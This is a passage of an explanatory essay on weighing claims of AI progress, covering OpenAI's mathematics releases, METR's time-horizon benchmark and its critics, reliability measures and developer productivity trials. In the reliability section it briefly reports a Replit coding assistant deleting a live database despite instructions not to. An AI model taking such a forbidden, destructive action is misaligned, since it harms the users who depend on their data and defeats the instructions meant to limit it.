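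The jump from 1% to 72% was still real progress on that test. Comparing Mythos's 4.4% with the older model's 1% would understate the improvement, because the older model had the two easy bugs available and nearly always failed anyway. Wiblin's summary needed only one more sentence, giving the 4.4% figure, which Anthropic had published.

### From ten chosen results to a count

OpenAI's own reporting improved during 2026. In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results it had selected. Willison (2026) noticed that the paper omitted how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. The ten results were still good evidence of what the model could do, since OpenAI formalised the proofs in Lean, but they did not show how often it succeeded.

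On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and this time it disclosed how many problems the model had received. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts the total at about 4,000, so the model produced a publishable result on about 9% of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, add that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. It therefore fully solved about 230 problems, or 6% of those it received. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

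These were all open research problems, so a 94% failure rate is less bad than it sounds. Leech and colleagues suggest that the day of the release may have been the biggest in the history of mathematics. They also mention that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, much higher than October's. The lower rate in October may reflect a harder list of problems rather than a worse model.

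OpenAI may have published its failures partly because mathematicians had complained. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits advice from a group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. That group's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) drew on more than 600 replies to a survey about an earlier occasion when OpenAI said it had many results but gave no details.

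OpenAI's account still has gaps. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, so human help was probably small. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them. It also said that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which leaves out the time spent on failed attempts. If those took as long, the total is about 32 hours for each problem with a result. One of the most important results, a 199-page proof about the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure, so the average is a poor guide to how much computing time it took.

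### A list that no company chose

OpenAI picked the 4,000 problems itself and could have picked ones that looked easy for its model. To rule this out, someone else has to choose the problems by a rule unrelated to what AI is good at.

In December 2026, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a year, and the six-month total exceeded the total for 1992 to 2025. In November, as part of this wave, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

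Ranking problems by mentions addresses the concern about cherry-picking because thousands of mathematicians, writing for their own reasons, determined which problems would be near the top. An AI company cannot add an easy problem to the list or drop a hard one, and readers can see which problems remain unsolved. AI also does not seem to be solving only conjectures that happen to have a counterexample. Among djbinder's top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release.

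Other lists give similar results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures that Bloom chose in August, and it credits many of the solutions to OpenAI's release. Bloom chose the conjectures before any of the solutions existed, which may be the best protection against selection bias. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by AI models' judgments of their importance, and OpenAI's October release included results on 90 of the 500. Three different ways of choosing problems give shares between 18% and 32%, so the pace of AI progress in mathematics does not depend on a favourable choice of problems.

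However, frequent mention is a sign of fame, and a problem can be famous because it is easy to state rather than because it is especially deep or difficult. A ranking made afterwards has to exclude papers that a solution prompted, or solved problems will rank too high. Some of the 32 solutions came from people with heavy AI assistance, not from AI working alone. The list also doesn't show how many attempts each solution took, which can matter a lot. One attempt at $300 solved 3% of Bloom's conjectures, while everyone's efforts together solved 25%. The 32 problems are excellent evidence that mathematics is moving at an unprecedented speed, but they don't show how likely a particular system is to solve the next problem someone gives it.

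### Questions to ask

Many demonstrations come with much less information than this. If the result itself is sound, the reader can still conclude that the system is able to do the task, and should treat the success rate as unknown. These questions help to establish whether anything stronger is justified:

- Does the author claim that the system can do the task or that it usually does? If only that it can, the main thing to check is whether the result is genuine.
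- Who chose the tasks, and had they already seen how the system did on them?
- How many tasks, attempts and systems were there in total, and what happened to the ones that the author doesn't describe?
- What did people contribute after the first prompt, and can outsiders read the full record?
- Who decided that the result was correct, and how? Could the system have found the answer in an existing paper?
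- If there is a percentage, what is it a percentage of? Seventy-two percent of attempts may involve only two bugs.
- How much did the failures cost, including the time people spent finding out that they were failures?
- Would the author have published anything if the attempt had failed?

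## From a success rate to reliability

A success rate holds only for the tasks that produced it. An AI system that completes nine in ten short jobs may fail at most long ones. METR's time horizon, the measure that Shumer cited, combines success and task length in a single number. By itself, it gives little information about *reliability*, or how consistently a system succeeds on repeated attempts at the same or a similar task.

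### How METR calculates a time horizon

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR first timed professionals with about five years' experience on 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took a few seconds (picking out a shell script from four file names) and the longest took 30 hours. METR defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, though it had to estimate the length of some tasks. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times.

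Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results, using the logarithm of human time. One way to write the curve is:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *p* is the model's chance of success, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. If *h* is one hour and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task.

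A 50% chance of success could mean that the model always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half, or that it has an even chance on every task. Actual results fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When a system attempted a task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if only the task's length and luck mattered.

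As with the Erdős problems, failure often depends on the task rather than on luck, so a user who learns which kinds of task a system can do may get a success rate well above 50%.

### Asking for more than 50%

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple way to convert a 50% horizon into a stricter one. Suppose that a system has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its chance of success then halves with every additional *T*₅₀, the 50% horizon, just as a radioactive substance decays by half with every half-life:

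*p*(*t*) = 2^(−*t* / *T*₅₀)

A system with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. From that, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes.

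The horizon shrinks so much because small errors compound. If a job has 20 steps and the system gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To finish the whole job 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time. But this assumes that any mistake makes the whole job fail. If the system notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.5%, and it finishes the job 90% of the time.

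Models have become better at recovering from mistakes. METR's researchers read a sample of failed attempts, and in 12 of GPT-4's 31 failures the model had kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later model o1 did so in 2 of 32, although it was failing on harder tasks.

### Where the constant failure rate fits badly

Ord's formula makes the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's original paper found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the formula was already somewhat too optimistic. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 15. The formula was much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes,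 where the formula gives 93.

The 27-minute figure is uncertain. METR reads both the 50% and 80% horizons off the same two-parameter curve, so a few failures on very short tasks can flatten the curve and make the 80% horizon much shorter. METR (2026) also corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the gap between the two horizons may be smaller than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian add that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so it is hard to tell where in that range a horizon lies. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are off by a factor of ten.

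In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival, which allows the failure rate to change during a task:

*p*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t* / *T*₅₀)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's formula. When *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, who withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He now thinks it overstates success on short tasks and understates it on long ones.

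The choice of curve makes little difference near 50% but an enormous one at 99%. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 10 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve, if the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon | 2.4 hours | 56 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes | 37 seconds |

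Ord says that the logistic and Weibull 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20 for the curves that Hamilton fitted. The data can't show which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven, and he estimates that telling them apart would take more than 10,000 tasks. Any quoted 99% horizon therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve. METR doesn't publish one, partly because a few broken tasks could change it a great deal.

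It is also unclear whether the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate, but some tasks are harder than others. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, so the remaining attempts are mostly at easy tasks, and the average rate falls even though the rate within each task stays constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can be compatible with a falling, constant or rising rate within each task. In Zhao's experiments on two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, even though those steps were the same in both versions of the task. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* doesn't model steps and instead treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating. That explains METR's data about as well, so the data are weak evidence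 that models fail long tasks because small errors accumulate.

### Doing the same thing again

Repeating a task measures reliability more directly than any curve. τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, was an early test of this kind. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single tries but only 25% of the time when it had to succeed eight times in a row. That is a large drop, but the second figure would have been 2% if every try at every task had the same independent 61% chance of success.

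In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models much newer than GPT-4o (2024) on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. A model passed a family only if it answered each variant correctly four times, for 16 correct answers in all. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but passed only 86% of families on average.

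Small differences between models on single tries became large when a model had to answer correctly on all 16 tries. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% to 92.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 from 91.2% to 63.0%. Here too, multiplying the single-try rates would have given far too low an estimate, since 0.912 to the power of 16 is 23%. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time.

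Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so these error rates don't apply to everyday use. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes in visual perception, so someone who works only with text should expect fewer errors. People working without tools got 90.8% right on a single try, which is below the best models, even after the researchers had dropped every question that more than one of four people missed. The exam is good evidence that models are inconsistent on easy questions, but it doesn't show that people are more consistent, because nobody asked them to answer 16 times.

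Scores on the exam are rising quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 50% of families and Fable 5.2 passed 74%. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic about the trend in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The Princeton group tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a test of web research and other assistant work. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, deliberately made tools fail and asked the models how confident they were. Accuracy rose a lot, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Models still often succeeded on one run and failed on the next, and many were sensitive to wording. But the models' stated confidence matched their results better than before, and the newest models broke the rules less often.

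Part of the disagreement is about what "reliability" means. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't depend on ability, so their score for consistent outcomes is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate on a task. A system that always fails scores 1, the maximum. A newer system that succeeds four times in five on each of the same tasks scores only 0.36, although users would prefer it. Their result therefore shows that newer systems remain unpredictable, but the number of tasks that people can count on AI to finish could still have increased greatly. Kelly and colleagues' measure is closer to what most users want to know.

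### The argument over the 50% threshold

Many critics of METR share Marcus's complaint that a 50% horizon hides unreliability. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that progress looks much more modest in absolute terms at 80%, and warns against reading too much into even the 80% figures. Opus 4.5 is a good example, because its horizon drops from "nearly five hours" at 50% to less than half an hour at 80%.

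METR has a good statistical reason for choosing 50%, though. It is the easiest point to estimate because tasks near it produce many successes and many failures. A model that succeeds 99% of the time would fail about twice in 200 attempts, so a single faulty task could change its measured failure rate by half.

METR's defenders can also point to the trend, which Fox found to have the same shape at both thresholds. In METR's 2025 paper, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. If the 80% horizon stays five times shorter than the 50% horizon, it reaches any given length 2.3 doublings later, which is 16 months if horizons double every seven months and nine months if they double every four. For 99%, the curves in the table imply a delay of between six and ten doublings, or roughly two to six years. This is a serious correction to a forecast about unsupervised work,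 but it doesn't refute the forecast. The 99% estimate also assumes that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the others, which METR expects but nobody has measured. Even the two measured horizons don't always rise together. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was no better than those of older models.

People fail at these tasks too. In the original study, 286 of 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and Ord estimates from METR's graph that people succeed half the time on tasks of about an hour and a half. On that measure, several models have overtaken METR's testers. But people's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. With a constant failure rate, they would have had a 0.4% chance of success on 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

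*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes defining a model's horizon as the longest task on which it does at least as well as people, instead of using a fixed 50% success rate. The idea is sensible, but the result is very unstable. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon comes to 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* explains that this drops to 36 minutes if better-motivated people would have done twice as well on the longest tasks. METR's testers did not have strong incentives, so their failures are weak evidence for either a long or a short horizon.

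### What success rate is enough?

The best defence of a 50% horizon is that an unreliable system can still save time when its work is quick to check. Suppose a job takes a person *H* hours, checking the AI's attempt takes *c* hours, and the attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If the attempt fails, the person does the job from scratch. The expected time is *c* + (1 − *p*)*H*, which is less than *H* whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*H*. For a four-hour job that takes an hour to check, any success rate above 25% saves time on average, and a rate of 50% saves an hour. If checking takes three hours, the success rate must be above 75% to save time.

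This only works if the person finds the mistakes, which becomes less likely once people stop checking, as Marcus's programmer friend feared.

When nobody checks, the cost of a mistake sets the standard. If the AI saves *H* hours each time and a mistake costs *L* hours, it is worth using only when *p* is greater than 1 − *H*/*L*. The rates below are illustrations and not industry standards:

| Use | What catches a mistake | Success rate needed |
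|---|---|---|
| Proofs in Lean, or code with thorough tests | A computer, at almost no cost | A few per cent can be enough |
| A four-hour analysis that an expert can check in an hour | The expert | Above 25% |
| Replies to customers that save 10 minutes each, where a mistake costs 10 hours | The customer, afterwards | Above 98.3% |
| Database changes that save 10 minutes each, where a mistake costs 1,000 hours | Nobody, until it is too late | Above 99.98% |

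Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that a system with a 90% success rate may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. They mention an AI coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Aviation is far stricter, and the US target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

The same model can therefore be ready for one job and years away from being ready for another. If its 50% horizon is 12 hours, it would be well worth trying on a 12-hour programming job that someone can check in two hours. At the 98.3% success rate needed for the customer replies, its horizon would be between one and 17 minutes, depending on which of the three curves is right.

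## Checking the benchmark behind the trend

Every horizon quoted so far, including the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, depends on which tasks METR chose and how long it estimates people need to complete them. If the tasks are easier than real work, or the estimates are wrong, even a well-fitted curve will be misleading, and many forecasts would contain the same error. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known AI 2027 scenario, considers METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

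The harshest audit is Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, in Transformer. He argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, and that people should abandon it rather than correct it. METR did not comment for his article, but on 22 January 2026 it published a note on the benchmark's limitations by Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors. Kwa answers critics in general, without naming Witkin. He concedes many of the same weaknesses but stands by the paper's main result, the rate of growth.

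### Tasks that a computer can mark

The original benchmark had 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 were software tasks from the HCAST collection that take from about a minute to 30 hours, and seven were long AI research problems. METR's researchers listed several ways in which these tasks differ from ordinary work. A program scores every task, so the goal has to be clear. The AI works alone, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, resources are seldom short, and usually nothing changes unless the AI changes it. In ordinary work, a programmer's client may change the request halfway through, or a colleague may be editing the same file.

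METR also rated the tasks of a minute or longer on 16 kinds of "messiness". No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its headline. The result deserved more attention, but it covers models released up to March 2025, and a low success rate at one date doesn't show whether AI is improving more slowly on messy tasks than on tidy ones.

AI models practise on tasks with automatic scoring, as Kahn explained, so Kwa also cautions that any task METR can score this way could be a training exercise. To avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do, which Kwa admits is hard.

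### Solutions that were already public

A model can also pass a test by remembering the answer. METR acknowledges that about 34% of the HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models have probably seen in training. Witkin tried to find out how many of these tasks were in the time-horizon benchmark. He worked with families of similar tasks, such as looking up simple facts on Wikipedia, and confirmed 35 of the 46 HCAST families that METR used. Of those, eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions.

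He concludes that almost two-thirds of the HCAST tasks carry some risk of contamination. But the true figure is 60% of task families, and the share of tasks could be higher or lower because families differ in size. The problem is also much milder when only a task's question is public and not its answer.

Witkin shows that models could have memorised solutions, but not that they did. An outsider could try to check this with METR's published raw data, by comparing success rates on tasks with public solutions and tasks of similar length without them. Leaked solutions could raise any model's score, but they would distort the trend mainly if newer models remember more of them than older models did. That is plausible, since newer models have usually seen more text.

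### The people behind the hours

Witkin's best criticism concerns the human timings. HCAST's creators recruited 140 engineers, mostly through METR employees' professional contacts. METR used 286 of their successful attempts, or about three per task. The sample is very small and was not chosen to represent software engineers in general. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable timing for 29% of the tasks in the current version of the benchmark and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

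Witkin also objects that METR paid these engineers by the hour, which rewards slowness. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus a bonus for success of half their hourly rate times the average time on the task. The fastest got a further bonus of their full rate times that average. Witkin says that most people still had a financial reason to go slowly, but this isn't obvious. Suppose a task takes four hours on average. Someone on $75 an hour gains $75 by taking an extra hour, but risks losing a speed bonus of $300. Taking the extra hour pays only if it reduces their chance of being fastest by less than 25 percentage points. With about three people per task, the reduction could be more or less than that.

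METR's own checks are much better evidence that the timings are too long. Its researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR also gave some real issues from its code to its contractors and to the engineers who maintained that code, and the maintainers were five to 18 times faster.

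METR now says that its timings probably overstate how long an expert would take, and compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. A "12-hour task" therefore takes 12 hours for a competent newcomer to the project. If the ratio from METR's own code held, someone who knows the project might need between 40 minutes and two and a half hours.

Other choices make the timings shorter. For example, METR ignores failed attempts, although someone giving up after six hours suggests that the task takes longer than that. Kwa agrees that counting failures would raise the task lengths, but says that people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

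### Wrong hours, right slope

If every human timing were five times too long, every horizon would also be five times too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. Correcting the timings would only delay the date at which AI reaches a given horizon. At four months per doubling, a factor of five means a delay of about nine months, as with the 80% horizons, and a factor of 18 would mean about 17 months.

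Witkin anticipates this defence and replies that the error probably isn't uniform. Expertise may save a few seconds on a short task and days on a long one. If so, the long tasks are much shorter than METR thinks, and AI has improved more slowly. He is right in principle but doesn't estimate the size of the effect. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings. Suppose the shortest timings are correct, the longest are ten times too long, and the error grows steadily in between. The tasks then span a factor of only 1,000, or ten doublings, and a doubling time of seven months becomes a little over nine. That error would matter to a forecaster, but growth would still be very fast.

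Kwa also thinks such errors would have little effect on the long-run trend. He is less comfortable about the recent trend, because most of the longer tasks have no human timings. His colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that if METR's estimates for those tasks are consistently wrong, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much the human task times affect the trend. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, and its error bars reflect only the choice of tasks. ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with uncertainty about the human times, allowing for the small number of attempts, the failures, and the tasks nobody completed. The error bars on the horizons widened by 14%, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

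The horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two engineers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from five to 28 hours.

METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, but ErnestScribbler could not test this because METR has not released the necessary data. If it did, the long tasks would take a typical engineer longer than METR's timings suggest, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. Witkin's concern about expertise suggests a bias in the opposite direction, so better timings would not necessarily support the sceptics.

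### Too few long tasks

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly drawing random sets of tasks from its own list, recalculating the horizon each time, and taking the range that contains 95% of the results. The top of the Opus 4.6 interval is more than 12 times the bottom. That is 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at four months per doubling.

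The interval is wide because the benchmark contains few tasks that are hard enough. Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. With so few, the estimated horizon can be short or very long depending on whether a random draw of tasks happens to include several failures. The human times for many of the 19 tasks are also estimates, and Cotra says she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

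The count of 14 out of 19 is more informative than the 12-hour figure because it doesn't depend on Opus 4.6's exact horizon. It shows that the model could, at least some of the time, complete most of the tasks in this collection that would take a person longer than a working day.

Two models can also really differ even when their intervals overlap. Opus 4.5's interval, 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, overlaps a good deal with its successor's. But both models attempted the same tasks, and a set that is unusually hard for one will usually be hard for the other. Kwa explains that this makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the individual estimates, though he sees no point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead.

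By May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In March, Cotra had already described the benchmark as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. The intervals widened because the models had improved so much, so sceptics are wrong to cite them as a sign that progress has stalled.

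METR's chart also omits some of the best models. At that point it had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR says it has the capacity to test only some releases.

### When the test changes

In January 2026, METR had tried to fix the benchmark's shortage of hard tasks by releasing a new version. Version 1.1 has 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. (Cotra's 19 is probably a narrower count.) New versions are necessary, but a forecaster who combines old and new scores has to check that both are on the same scale.

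In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR reported the same doubling time on both versions, 196 days. This is reassuring but not independent confirmation. The versions share 155 tasks, as Zhao points out, and METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. It used their old results in both trends, and the earliest points strongly influence the slope of a line.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven systems that METR measured on both versions of its benchmark. For every doubling of the horizon on the old version, the new version showed about 1.2 doublings, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. At that rate, tenfold growth on the old version would be 16-fold on the new one. A chart that uses old scores for early models and new scores for later ones could therefore show an acceleration that comes partly from the change of test. Seven systems are too few to settle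 the matter, and Costa estimates that researchers would need about 31 to detect a 10% difference between the versions.

Changes in the analysis can also alter the trend. The modelling mistake that METR corrected in March had inflated recent horizons more than early ones, so correcting it slightly lowered the estimated growth rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that modelling choices matter more as the benchmark saturates.

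### Equal steps on the chart

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from three minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. The standard analysis assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve fitted to results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty mainly from which systems had solved it, much as an exam board can judge how hard a question is by which candidates get it right.

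Nguyen and Fithian's curve rises fairly steadily except between two and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. The step from three minutes to 30 therefore required much less improvement than the step from 30 minutes to five hours. To check the curve, they hid groups of related tasks and predicted the results on them. Overall, their method did better than a version of METR's on all 12 measures, though the difference was too small to be clear for most individual systems.

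The correction mainly affects older models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, moving some of them outside METR's original error bars. The two methods nearly agree on the strongest models. Both also show exponential growth, which Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute, even though neither uses release dates to estimate the horizons. If anything, their finding makes recent progress look better, because horizons have kept growing quickly past 30 minutes, where models no longer benefit from the flat stretch.

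The finding is more troubling for anyone who wants to extrapolate the trend. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than a day must follow the same pattern. Difficulty might rise steeply, or it might level off again, in which case horizons could increase sharply with little real improvement.

### METR's November update

METR published a larger set of results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original benchmark, and more open-ended ones. Growth remained exponential for some abilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The rate of about tenfold a year mentioned earlier means a doubling every 3.6 months,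 about half the seven months in METR's first paper.

The models did worse when success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, which is part of its own staff's job, and the staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks matter because forecasts of very rapid progress often assume that AI will take over AI research, which involves deciding which questions are worth asking as well as writing code.

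But the models are improving at these tasks too. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". This is consistent with the staff's verdict if a design can be just about competent but not worth using. No one can yet calculate a growth rate from these ratings. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on tasks of this kind to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers who measured agents' reliability, welcomed the new tests but said much more work was needed.

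### How far the trend reaches

One reader answered Witkin with a METR study that found similar exponential growth in several fields outside software. Witkin replied that this was weak confirmation because many of those horizons rely on guessed human times, the tasks are as tidy as the software tasks, and AI companies train their models hard on all of them. The same errors could therefore affect every trend, so he is right that these trends count for less than the same number of independent studies would.

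Even if the growth rates are similar, the levels differ greatly. Kwa says that horizons for mathematics are close to those for software, but that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a 12-hour horizon in software would mean between seven and 18 minutes of screen work, although the gap may have changed since METR measured it in 2025. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. The recent speed-up may apply to even fewer kinds of task. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

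Forecasters also have few other measurements to compare with METR's. Costa collected 71 quantitative results about AI progress, such as benchmark scores and field experiments, and found that 52 of them, or 73%, came from METR's time-horizon work. He probably counted the 50% and 80% horizons separately, since the 52 results covered only 26 systems. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 58%, but the collection would still depend heavily on one organisation's tasks and methods.

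The evidence is even thinner for forecasts that link horizons to computing power. Of the 62 systems in Costa's sample, only seven had both a METR horizon and an estimate of the computing power used to train them. Companies that sell access to closed models often keep their training compute secret. Costa found no horizons for the 35 models whose developers had released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That is partly due to his sample, since METR has measured some open models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Costa concludes that a forecaster has to defend the measurements as well as the curve, not that forecasting is impossible.

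Witkin has shown that nobody should take METR's hours at face value, but not that the chart is worthless. The best-supported claim is that AI systems have been completing longer and longer software tasks with checkable answers, with the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 and faster more recently. Better timings might change that rate modestly, but no reanalysis so far has made the growth disappear. A claim that a particular model has a 12-hour horizon is much less well supported and should always include its uncertainty interval. Claims about other kinds of work need separate evidence.

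## Comparing test results with measured work

A person who uses AI for a job knows how long the job took, but can only guess how long it would have taken without AI. Shumer's account of his work has this problem, and so do programmers' complaints that AI wastes their time. A comparison group replaces the guess with a measurement of how long similar people or similar jobs take without AI. Without that measurement, a reader can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of an easier week or a more motivated user.

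In the first half of 2025, METR tested how accurate such guesses are. It recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who listed jobs from their own to-do lists, broken into pieces of an hour or two. For each of the 246 jobs, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI, so hard jobs were equally likely to fall in either group. Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026). The developers believed that AI had shortened the work by 20%.

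AI tools have changed so much that this result no longer measures their current effect, but it is still useful as a warning about self-reports. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI changed the value of their work. METR suspects that they had the earlier findings in mind. If so, people report smaller gains once they know how wrong such reports can be.

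### A trial that lost its comparison group

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The estimates were more favourable to AI than those from the first experiment. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with no effect.

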